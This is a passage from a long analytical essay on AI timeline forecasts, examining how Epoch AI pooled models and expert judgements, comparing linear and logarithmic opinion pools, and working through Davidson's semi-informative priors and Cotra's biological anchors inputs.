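Epoch AI tentatively explained the gap between the two pools. The outside-view models assign a lot of probability to dates centuries away, which probably corresponds to futures where TAI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Most of the human forecasters seemed to take an inside view, based on recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs. Epoch AI could not tell whether the forecasters rejected the slower models or accepted their reasoning but chose different inputs. It also suspected that the forecasters were using information that none of the models contained.

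The review's figures support the first part of this explanation. Biological anchors alone has a median of 2052, only seven years later than the pooled judgements. Adding the other four models to the average accounts for the other 37 years of the gap, and nearly all of those four models' weight belongs to outside-view models. Samotsvety's forecasts are a direct example. The one in the table is an update, with much earlier dates than the one from September 2022. Epoch AI attributed a large part of the change to the team's move away from outside-view models.

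The remaining seven-year difference may arise because biological anchors is older than most of the judgements. Cotra finished the draft in 2020, whereas four of the five judgements date from 2022 or later. Between 2020 and 2022, her personal forecast, which still relied on the biological anchors framework, moved from about 2052 to 2040. She had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough, and had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative. An updated version of biological anchors might therefore have given an earlier date than the pooled judgements.

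The human forecasters may have influenced one another, so none of this shows that they were right to discount the base rates. In the same LessWrong discussion, one commenter complained that Cotra and Karnofsky had influenced each other heavily through conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken biological anchors into account. The commenter saw this as an echo chamber, so gave more weight to semi-informative priors. The 2022 survey is a partial check. It drew on 738 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and few of them probably started from Cotra's report. Their median of 2059 is later than that of the pooled judgements but 30 years earlier than that of the pooled models. However, only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and Epoch AI warned that those expecting TAI soon may have been more likely to reply.

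Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the forum post, asked how much weight Epoch AI would give to each group of forecasts, and noted that the midpoint of the two medians, 2089 and 2045, is 2067. He received no reply in the thread. The review therefore has no single overall median, and "Epoch's median" could mean either one.

### The compute models that came too late

The review appeared on 17 January 2023. A draft of Davidson's compute-centric report was public by 8 February, and the final version is dated June. Epoch AI released its Direct Approach in April. Biological anchors was therefore the only model in the pool that forecast TAI from the computation needed to train a machine-learning system. Sandberg's model also depends on the price of computing, but it considers the computing needed to run a scanned brain. Because the review compares one compute model with several unrelated methods,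 it does not show how much compute models differ from one another.

Epoch AI wrote that it hoped to add significant new models to the review, but in August 2026 the page still listed the same ten forecasts. Neither Epoch AI nor anyone else seems to have published a later pool that includes the Direct Approach or Davidson's model. Qureshi did not pool the forecasts in his 2024 review, and referred readers to Epoch's review for a more direct comparison. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cites Epoch's review as a guide to the literature. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues describe all three compute models and advise decision-makers not to treat forecasts as independent data points to be averaged. They suggest asking which view of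 technological change lies behind each forecast, and testing plans against several such views.

For a rough estimate of what the missing models might have changed, suppose the staff had given the Direct Approach half of the 0.50 weight on biological anchors. Qureshi reports that the Direct Approach gives 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2033. Linear interpolation gives about 35% by 2030, which would raise the pooled probability for that year from 8% to about 15%. The Direct Approach gives at least 50% by 2050 and, with Epoch AI's inputs, 76% by 2070, so the pooled figure for 2050 would rise from 27% to no more than about 34%. The pooled median would probably stay in the 2080s, because the outside-view models would still have almost half the weight. To bring it close to the judgements' median of 2045, the staff would also have had to reduce the weight on the base rates.

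## How the averaging rule changes the pooled date

Epoch AI used a linear pool for its five models and a logarithmic pool for its five human forecasts, and the two medians were 44 years apart. Swapping the rules would barely change that gap. But averaging the dates instead of the probabilities can move a median by centuries, and forecasters disagree about which rule is right.

### Four rules

Write Fᵢ(t) for the probability that forecast *i* gives to TAI by year *t*, and wᵢ for its weight, with the weights adding up to one. The linear pool is

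F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

The logarithmic pool works with odds, o = F / (1 − F), so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. It raises each forecast's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together and converts the product back into a probability:

o(t) = o₁(t)^w₁ × o₂(t)^w₂ × … × oₙ(t)^wₙ, and F(t) = o(t) / (1 + o(t))

The third rule averages years at a fixed probability. If tᵢ(p) is the year in which forecast *i* reaches probability *p*, then

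t(p) = w₁t₁(p) + w₂t₂(p) + … + wₙtₙ(p)

The last rule takes the median:

F(t) = the middle value of F₁(t), F₂(t), …, Fₙ(t)

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, calls averaging probabilities "vertical" and averaging years "horizontal". The median gives the same curve in both directions because cumulative probability never falls over time. The mean gives different curves, and taking it horizontally has a serious flaw. Dates can be indefinitely late but not indefinitely early, so a few very late ones dominate the result. A forecast that never reaches 50% also has no median year to average.

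The rules also produce curves of different widths. Take two bell-shaped forecasts with medians of 2040 and 2060, each with 20 years between its 10% and 90% points. With equal weights, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the average of years all have a median of 2050. Averaging the years keeps the 20-year spread. The linear pool widens it to 33 years, because the disagreement between the forecasts adds to the uncertainty. The logarithmic pool narrows it to about 17 years.

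### Epoch's five models by hand

For 2050, the models' probabilities are 47% (biological anchors), 11% (semi-informative priors), 8% (phase transitions), 8% (insights) and 25% (brain emulation). With the staff's average weights, the linear pool gives

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.16 × 8% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% = 28.9%

The corresponding odds are 0.887, 0.124, 0.087, 0.087 and 0.333, and the logarithmic pool gives

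0.887^0.50 × 0.124^0.28 × 0.087^0.16 × 0.087^0.03 × 0.333^0.03 = 0.319

which is a probability of 24.2%. The same calculations for other years, and the two remaining rules, give:

| Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 6% | 29% | 51% | late 2090s |
| Logarithmic pool | 6% | 24% | 51% | late 2090s |
| Median, equal weights | 4% | 11% | 21% | after 2100 |
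| Average of years | – | – | – | 2102 or later |

The linear figures differ slightly from Epoch AI's published ones, which come from fitted curves.

The two pools differ by five percentage points in 2050 and agree in 2100. Probabilities near 0% or 100% have more influence on the logarithmic pool. In 2050 all five models give probabilities below 50%, so this extra influence lowers the pooled probability. By 2100 two models are near 80% or 90% and three are near 20%, so the upward and downward effects roughly cancel.

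The choice of rule matters even less for the human forecasts. A linear pool of the five gives 24% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 85% by 2100, and a logarithmic pool gives 24%, 57% and 88%. The 44-year gap between Epoch AI's two medians therefore comes from the forecasts and their weights, and would exist even if Epoch AI had used the same rule for both groups.

Averaging the years gives a date later than 2102. The table lists two of the medians only as "after 2100" and a third only as "after 3000". Setting these to 2100 and 3000 gives an average of 2102, so the true average must be later. How much later depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody takes seriously as dates. For example, each extra century in the semi-informative priors median adds 28 years to the average.

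A weighted median has a different weakness. Biological anchors has exactly half the weight, so any probability from 25% to 47% counts as the weighted median for 2050. If its weight rises to 0.52, the average of the eight printed weights, the weighted median equals the biological anchors probability and the other four models have no influence.

### Rival models and the linear pool

Epoch AI justified the linear pool by treating each model as a set of assumptions that might be true. If Aᵢ stands for the assumptions of model *i*, then

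P(TAI) = P(A₁) × P(TAI | A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) × P(TAI | Aₙ)

where P(TAI | Aᵢ) is the probability of TAI if those assumptions hold. The weights stand in for the P(Aᵢ). This is a standard identity of probability theory, but it requires exactly one of the sets of assumptions to be true. They have to be mutually exclusive, so that no two hold together, and exhaustive, so that at least one holds.

Epoch AI's five models are not mutually exclusive. Engineers could learn to emulate brains even if biological anchors is right about machine learning. Semi-informative priors deliberately leaves out most of what people know about how AI works, and its 11% may be a sensible estimate from that limited information even if biological anchors is right about the computation TAI needs. Only some pairs of assumptions conflict. For example, the insights-based model assumes that computing power alone will not be enough.

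The models also don't cover every possibility. Suppose there is a 30% chance that none of them is essentially right, and the staff's weights divide the other 70% among them. The five models then contribute 0.7 × 28.9%, or about 20 percentage points, to the probability of TAI by 2050. The remaining 30% could add between 0 and 30 points, so the total could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. That range is much wider than the difference between the linear and logarithmic pools.

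The identity also holds only if each forecast is conditional on its model being right. The Biological anchors forecast doesn't quite meet this condition, because Cotra set aside 10% of the probability in case the model's estimates are all too low. The forecast therefore already includes some doubt about the model before the staff's weights add more.

Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, describe a linear pool as a lottery that picks one source at random and then draws an outcome from that source's distribution. They argue that this description is usually wrong when several sources hold partial information about the same object, such as the rock at one location. In their simulations of two common geological models, the logarithmic pool predicted best and the linear pool worst. The lottery fits Epoch AI's five models only in part, because some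 are rival theories but others summarise different evidence about the same future. The linear pool is a reasonable approximation for combining them, but its formula does not prove that it is the right choice.

### Why linear pools come out too wide

Another problem with linear pools is that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, as *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to whole distributions. If the separate distributions are neither too wide nor too narrow, their linear pool is too wide, or underconfident, because each distribution already includes its forecaster's uncertainty and the pool adds the disagreement between forecasters.

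The extra width can help because people's distributions are often too narrow, which Gneiting and Ranjan think partly explains why linear pools have done well in practice. Their theorem proves Epoch AI's pool too wide only if the five models are calibrated, which nobody can check. The pool is wide, with a 10% chance of TAI by 2032 and a 90% chance only by 3022, but much of that width comes from the long tails of the outside-view models themselves.

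The known corrections do not transfer well to AI timelines. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) pooled forecasts of the first hard freeze of autumn in Norway and nearby areas. One of their methods applies a linear pool and then reshapes the result to remove the excess width. They estimated how much to reshape it from the forecasts and freeze dates of many past autumns. There are no past arrivals of TAI from which to make a similar estimate.

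*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* reports that linear pools become more underconfident as the forecasters' means move further apart. It proposes a simpler remedy, discarding the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. This is drastic with only five models. For 2050, it would remove biological anchors, the model Epoch AI's staff trusted most, and leave an equal-weight average of 15%.

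### Shared evidence and the logarithmic pool

Epoch AI argued that the human forecasts each already took everything into account, so it made more sense to combine their information using forecasting best practice. The relevant part of the forecasting community considered that to be the geometric mean of odds.

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that it is externally Bayesian. Suppose a group of forecasters sees new evidence and agrees on how strongly it favours one outcome over another. They could update their own probabilities and then pool them, or pool first and update the result. A rule is externally Bayesian if both orders always give the same answer. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain conditions only the logarithmic pool has this property. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*,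 surveyed this and related work on pooling expert opinion.

Epoch AI's five models illustrate this property. Suppose a research result is twice as likely if TAI will arrive by 2050 as if it will not. Observing that result doubles each model's odds of TAI by 2050. The logarithmic pool rises from 24% to 39% whether the update comes before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 41.5% if the update comes before pooling and 44.8% if it comes after.

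The linear pool's discrepancy arises only because the weights stay fixed. Of the five models, Biological anchors gave the highest probability to TAI by 2050, and so to the new result. If the five models are rival theories, its weight should increase. When the weights are updated according to how well each model predicted the result, the linear pool gives 44.8% in both orders. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to avoid linear pools of rival models.

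The argument is more persuasive when applied to human forecasters, provided they agree on what the evidence means. People who forecast AI progress often disagree about this. Someone who thinks larger language models could become TAI will interpret a new scaling result very differently from someone who thinks they won't.

The logarithmic pool also reacts strongly to extreme forecasts. Allard and colleagues point out that if one source gives an event a probability of zero, and no other source is certain that it will happen, the pool is zero too, whatever the weights. Probabilities close to zero have a similar but milder effect. For example, brain emulation has only 3% of the weight in Epoch AI's pool. If its probability for 2050 were one in a billion instead of 25%, the logarithmic pool would fall from 24% to 15%, while the linear pool would fall by less than one percentage point. Adamczewski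 could not apply logarithmic pooling directly to the survey of AI researchers because, for nearly every year, many of their fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%.

Whether that sensitivity is a fault depends on which errors matter. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roguhgarden, 2021) connects each pool to a scoring rule, a formula that scores a forecast once the outcome is known. The linear pool corresponds to the quadratic rule, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the truth. The logarithmic pool corresponds to the logarithmic rule, which gives a penalty of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the forecast probability of what happened. If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score almost the same under the quadratic rule but very differently under the logarithmic rule.

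Linear pooling corresponds exactly to the quadratic scoring rule, and logarithmic pooling to the logarithmic rule. Compared with tossing a coin to choose between biological anchors (47% by 2050) and semi-informative priors (11%), reporting their linear pool of 29% lowers the expected quadratic penalty by 0.032, whether or not TAI arrives by 2050. Reporting their logarithmic pool of 25% lowers the expected logarithmic penalty by 0.090, also in either case. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement under the matching scoring rule. Their result does not establish which scoring rule a user of timelines should adopt. A funder whose expected benefit is proportional to the probability of TAI by some date has little reason to care about the difference between 1% and 0.1%, unless the stakes are very large.

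### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argued against using the geometric mean of odds by default. His main example has three experts and three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the experts' odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only about 97%. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome one third.

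*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* answers that pooling over all three outcomes at once gives them equal odds, or one third each. The problem arises when someone merges B and C into "not A" before pooling. Mennen replied to a similar suggestion in the comments on his post that the pooled probability of A should not depend on whether anyone also asked the experts about B and C.

A logarithmic pool of timelines also depends on how the future is divided into periods. Biological anchors gives 47% to TAI by 2050, 31% to the following half-century and 22% to later or never. Semi-informative priors gives 11%, 9% and 80%. An equal-weight logarithmic pool over these three periods gives a 28% probability of TAI by 2050. If the pool uses only two periods, before and after 2050, it gives 25%. The linear pool gives 29% in both cases. Anyone who publishes a logarithmic pool of timelines should therefore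 say which periods they used.

Mennen also argued that averaging probabilities is right when one expert or model is reliable and nobody knows which. Many supporters of the geometric mean of odds accept this exception, and Epoch AI's use of two rules reflects it. Both kinds of average can still fail. In Mennen's example, two experts start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that lowers their probability to 25%. Together, the evidence justifies 10%, but both averages give 25% because neither can go outside the range of the forecasts. Some forecasters correct for this by "extremising", which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. The right power is two in this example, but it would be much closer to one for the five human forecasts of TAI, since the forecasters relied on much of the same evidence.

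Two examples from the comments on the same post show that the right averaging rule depends on more than the probabilities being averaged. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about one in 100, which is absurd, while the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 20 million. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine guess one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Here the arithmetic mean is much closer to the truth.

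The logarithmic pool works best when extreme forecasts come from people who know more. One commenter simulated experts who each observed the same developing process at a different moment. Later observers knew more and tended to give more extreme probabilities, and averaging the experts' log odds beat averaging their probabilities. Epoch AI's models have almost the opposite pattern. The lowest probabilities for 2050 come from outside-view models, and they are low largely because those models leave out the details of recent AI progress. This is a better argument for pooling the models linearly than the claim that their assumptions exclude one another.

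Supporters of the geometric mean of odds also have evidence from real forecasts. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, with recent predictions weighted more heavily, the geometric mean had an average logarithmic penalty of 0.370, against 0.392 for the arithmetic mean. Without the recency weights, the penalties were 0.409 and 0.438. Switching to the geometric mean reduced the penalty by 0.02 to 0.03, less than the 0.04 to 0.05 reduction from adding recency weights. These questions had many forecasters and known answers, so they provide little evidence about which rule suits five models of TAI.

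### Rules against weights

Epoch AI says its pooled model forecast depends even more on the averaging method than on the weights. The table below compares the two effects using the average weights, those of Respondent 5, who gave biological anchors the least weight, and those of Respondent 3, who gave it the most.

| Weights | Linear, 2050 | Logarithmic, 2050 | Linear, 2100 | Logarithmic, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
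| Respondent 5 | 16% | 13% | 33% | 31% |
| Staff average | 29% | 24% | 51% | 51% |
| Respondent 3 | 41% | 39% | 69% | 70% |

Replacing Respondent 5's weights with Respondent 3's raises the result for 2050 by about 25 percentage points under either averaging rule. Switching rules changes it by at most five points. Epoch AI's statement is therefore wrong by a wide margin for these two rules.

Epoch AI's finding that the result is sensitive to the choice of method is more plausible if the methods included medians and averages of years. Epoch AI did not list the methods it compared, but it attributed the sensitivity to how far apart the models' timelines were, and said the human forecasts were less affected because their tails were less heavy. Heavy tails distort an average of years the most. The unweighted median also gives a very different answer for 2050, 11% instead of 29%, but half of that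 difference comes from the change of weights. A linear pool with equal weights gives 20%, and taking the median accounts for the other nine points.

The weights also determine whether the median falls in this century. Both pools pass 50% in the 2060s with Respondent 3's weights, but neither reaches 50% by 2100 with Respondent 5's.

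## Joining a base-rate prior to a compute model: Davidson's semi-informative priors

The semi-informative priors model had a weight of 0.28 in Epoch's pool of five models, second only to biological anchors, and it lowered the result more than any other model. It may not belong in such a pool, because Davidson meant it as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and gets one update a year on the time, researchers and computation spent on AI and on whether anyone has built AGI. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson's central estimate is that in 2021 this person should give AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, but he thought anything from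 1% to 18% by 2036 was plausible. He chose 2036 to allow comparison with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10%.

### From Laplace's rule to a first-trial probability

The model treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases assumes that every value of the unknown chance is equally likely at the start. After *n* failures, the next trial then succeeds with probability 1/(*n* + 2). With one trial a year from 1956, there were 64 failures by 2020, so the rule gives a probability of AGI of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

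The trouble is what the rule implies before any failures. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. The second figure also depends on an arbitrary choice, since monthly trials would raise it to 99%. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, *f*, that reflects how hard AGI looked at the outset:

chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures = 1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

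Laplace's rule is the special case where *f* is 1/2. Davidson's best guess for yearly trials is 1/300, which amounts to a 50% chance of success within 299 years. The annual chance then starts at 1/300 and falls to 1/364 after 64 failures. To get the probability of AGI by 2036, multiply the chances of failing in each of the next 16 years:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

That leaves 4.2% for AGI. The full model has one more setting, which controls how fast failure lowers the estimate. Halving Davidson's usual value for this setting only reduces the result to 3.6%.

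In this example, 64 years without AGI lower the 16-year probability by less than one percentage point. It would have been 5.1% if research had started in 2020 with the same *f*. Failure lowers the forecast more for people who started out optimistic, and even they end up no higher than about 20%. Davidson concludes that "we have been trying for ages" is a poor reason for a very low forecast. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below 1% must have expected from the start that it would probably take more than a thousand years.

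Nearly everything therefore depends on *f*. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, which are groups of comparable cases:

| Reference class | Implied *f* for yearly trials | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 cautiously, 1/50 optimistically, at least 1/3000 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
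| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Across that range, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 1.5% to 8.9%.

### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

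Yearly trials ignore how fast the field is growing. Davidson's second version counts a 1% increase in the total researcher-years worked so far as one trial. He sets *f* so that the forecast would match the yearly version if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014. His preferred data show AI papers growing by about 11% a year. At that pace, one calendar year contains as many trials as two and a half years of typical growth. The 64 years to 2020 count as 159 typical years and the next 16 count as 40, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is

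40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8%

Faster growth adds failures to the past as well as chances to the future. Because *f* is low, the extra chances matter more.

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. One way to set *f* is to compare computation with research effort. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for an image-recognition benchmark by a factor of 44, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson inferred that one doubling of research effort was worth about five doublings of computation. This gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of about 10%.

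His other methods bring the compute model into the prior by taking *f* from biological quantities. The lifetime version assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time the largest training run matches the computation of a human brain over 30 years, which Davidson puts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's lifetime anchor has a much higher median, about 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolution version assumes a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. It starts counting only at 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks while engineers debug the system.

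There are 20 orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, or about 4,600 increases of 1%, so *f* is about 1/4,600. The language model GPT-3 had used up two and a half of those orders of magnitude by 2020. Davidson's central case has the largest run costing $1 billion by 2036 and computation becoming 100 times cheaper, which adds another 4.3. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then

4.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 4.3) = 16%

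Davidson also took the projected fall in prices from Cotra's draft, along with his high estimate of spending, $100 billion. He admitted that the biological estimates departed from the spirit of the exercise, since they are claims about what AGI requires, but he kept them because their results were broadly similar to those of his other methods. Averaging over the methods and a wide range of spending gave 15% for compute-based trials, compared with 4% for calendar years and 8% for research effort.

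### Weighting the trial definitions

Davidson initially gave each of the three kinds of trial a weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted for the absence of AGI by 2020 by multiplying each weight by the probability of no AGI by that year under its rule, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The table below applies this calculation to his central inputs.

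| Rule | Initial weight | Probability of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Research effort | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Compute, compared with research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% |
| Compute, lifetime | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Compute, evolution | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted total is 7.4%. Davidson reports 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%.

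The forecast would be 7.6% with the initial weights, so adjusting them barely changes it. The lifetime rule loses a third of its weight because it gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2020. The evolution rule gains weight, even though it gives the highest probability for 2036, because its trials start so late that few have failed.

Davidson first thought this adjustment was optional, but he changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose a button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The chance of ever hearing a sound cannot exceed 50%. But someone who keeps the weights equal after every silent press gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses.

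Much of this "outside-view" forecast depends on the compute model. In the table, the lifetime and evolution rules have about a quarter of the weight in 2020 but supply almost half of the probability of AGI by 2036. Epoch therefore counted some of the same numbers twice when it averaged semi-informative priors with biological anchors.

### Mixing the two views or updating one on the other

Epoch AI treated the prior and the compute model as rivals. With only these two models, and their weights rescaled to 36% and 64%, the linear pool for TAI by 2050 is

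0.36 × 11% + 0.64 × 47% = 34%

The objection is that averaging treats a prior as a rival hypothesis, when it is a starting point to be updated on evidence. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a positive test raises someone's probability of having it to 50%. Averaging the two figures to get 25.5% would be a mistake, because the 50% already takes the 1% into account. Similarly, 11% may be reasonable for someone who knows only the inputs to AI research, but anyone who has read Cotra's report has more evidence to consider.

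The alternative is to update the prior by multiplying its odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if TAI arrives by 2050 than if it does not. Moving from 11% to 47% requires a ratio of about seven. Epoch AI's weights imply a ratio of about four, though it never asked its staff for one. It asked them how accurate each model's assumptions were, which is an awkward question for semi-informative priors because Davidson calls the constant chance of success unrealistic and argues that the forecast does not depend on it.

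Updating also requires judgement, because nobody can calculate how likely Cotra's findings would be in a world where TAI arrives late. It also risks counting evidence twice, so anyone who plans to update on biological anchors should first take the compute rules out of the prior, which lowers its probability for 2036 from about 7% to 5%. Davidson's less formal advice is that readers who find Cotra's report convincing should move their probabilities towards hers, which in practice may look much like a weighted average.

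A better defence of mixing is that the prior stands for the possibility that no current model is right. Epoch AI suggests something similar when it explains the outside-view models' long tails as futures that need unforeseen breakthroughs. If a forecaster gives biological anchors a 70% chance of being right and would otherwise use the base rate, the probability of TAI by 2050 is 0.7 × 47% + 0.3 × 11%, or 36%. This is a legitimate use of the linear pool, and it covers the case that Epoch's formula leaves out.

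But this defence requires the weight to be the probability that all the causal models fail, rather than a score for how much the staff trust Davidson's method. Forecasters would also have no reason to return all the way to 11% if Cotra's estimates turned out to be worthless, because they would still know what AI systems can do, which Davidson's isolated observer does not. Updating is therefore the better way to use the prior, and mixing is at best a shortcut for people who cannot estimate the likelihood ratio.

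### What counts as an outside view

Mixing "the inside view" with "the outside view" also assumes that each is a single method. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argued that "outside view" had come to cover too many methods, and recommended replacing it with more specific terms such as "reference class forecasting", "trend extrapolation", "priors" and "deference". Kokotajlo, who had once urged people to use the outside view far more after studying the research on superforecasters, also objected to combining inside and outside views with weights chosen by intuition. He responded to someone's claim that we must rely on outside-view considerations to understand an AGI takeoff because nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

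The criticism applies to Davidson's report, which combines several of these methods. He takes *f* from reference classes and the number of future trials from extrapolated trends, and he acknowledged that he was slightly stretching the usual meaning of "outside view". Good results from reference-class forecasting in fields with many past cases therefore give limited support to his 8% and none to the evolution rule, which depends on a guess about what AGI requires.

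Forecasters who use reference classes can still disagree about which class to choose. Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time between the first idea for a machine and a working version. Davidson did not work out what these classes would imply, but a class full of ambitions that people pursued for centuries without success would presumably give a much lower *f*. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the choice of class makes a very big difference to the conclusions.

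A commenter on Davidson's forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, proposed testing the choice by checking whether the same prior works for other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. Davidson had already used a similar check to limit *f*. He counted about ten transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, and put the expected number to arrive within a decade below 0.5. That suggested an *f* below 1/100, although he had little confidence in the exact number. He also hoped someone would apply the method to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its probabilities would have been about right.

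A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch's summary, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, made a more basic complaint. They thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability, and called the method useless. Davidson's report partly answers this. The trials are only a convenient way to generate a curve, and other curves based on the same beliefs give similar results. For example, if the probability of success within the first century stays the same, the 4.2% for 2036 rises to 5.4% if AGI requires two separate achievements and to 6.9% if it requires 100. This addresses the unrealistic trials but not the choice of *f*, which changes the answer sixfold within Davidson's preferred range.

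### Rapid progress and a model that learns only from failure

Davidson's isolated observer would know that spending on AI had soared by 2026, but not what the research had achieved. Only AGI counts as a success, so each year without it is another failure. In the yearly version, five more failures after 2020 reduce the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/369. The probability of AGI by 2036 falls further, from 4.2% to 2.9%, mainly because only 11 years remain. Davidson's full central estimate falls from 8.0% to 4.6% when he assumes no AGI by 2025.

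Davidson made that calculation in 2021 for readers who thought the systems of the time were too weak for AGI to arrive within five years. The model omitted evidence that would have lowered its near-term forecast, and Davidson listed this as a weakness. By 2026, much of the omitted evidence would have raised it, including the AI solution to a problem of the Millennium Prize class, which came long before AI researchers had expected. The model has a simple adjustment for ruling out AGI in the next few years, but none for capabilities that arrive decades early.

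Updating can take such evidence into account. Suppose someone starts from 4.6% and judges that the progress of 2025 and 2026 is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Their probability rises to 33%. Someone who thinks AI could solve famous mathematical problems and still be decades from running a company might choose a ratio of two, which gives 9%. These two people can share Davidson's prior and still disagree about timelines because they disagree about what recent progress implies for AGI.

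A mixture with fixed weights handles the same evidence badly. If semi-informative priors keeps its weight of 0.28 and gives a 4.6% probability of AGI by 2036, the pooled probability cannot exceed 73%, even if every other model gives 100%. Updating the weights as evidence comes in would remove that ceiling, but the updates would have to depend on what AI systems had achieved as well as on whether AGI had arrived.

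## Inputs that later models took from biological anchors

Davidson's base-rate model takes several of its numbers from biological anchors, a competing model in Epoch's pool. The compute models that followed Cotra's report also draw heavily on it, but they kept different parts. An error in one of her inputs carries over only to the models that copied that input.

### Six anchors and three projections

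Each anchor in Cotra's weighted mixture has its own distribution over the computation TAI would have needed with 2020 algorithms, and its own rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
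| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | 10% | Higher still | – | No TAI this century |

Cotra set the weights starting with the anchors that require the most compute. She thought there was a 90% chance that the amount in the evolution anchor or less would be enough, and an 80% chance for the amount in the long-horizon anchor or less. That left 10% for "none of these" and 10% for the evolution anchor. She then divided the 80% among the other five anchors, giving the largest share to the medium horizon. She acknowledged that these choices depended on intuition. She thought 25% for "none of these" was defensible, and she could see how someone might lower the 80% to about a third.

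For the three horizon anchors, the requirement comes from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

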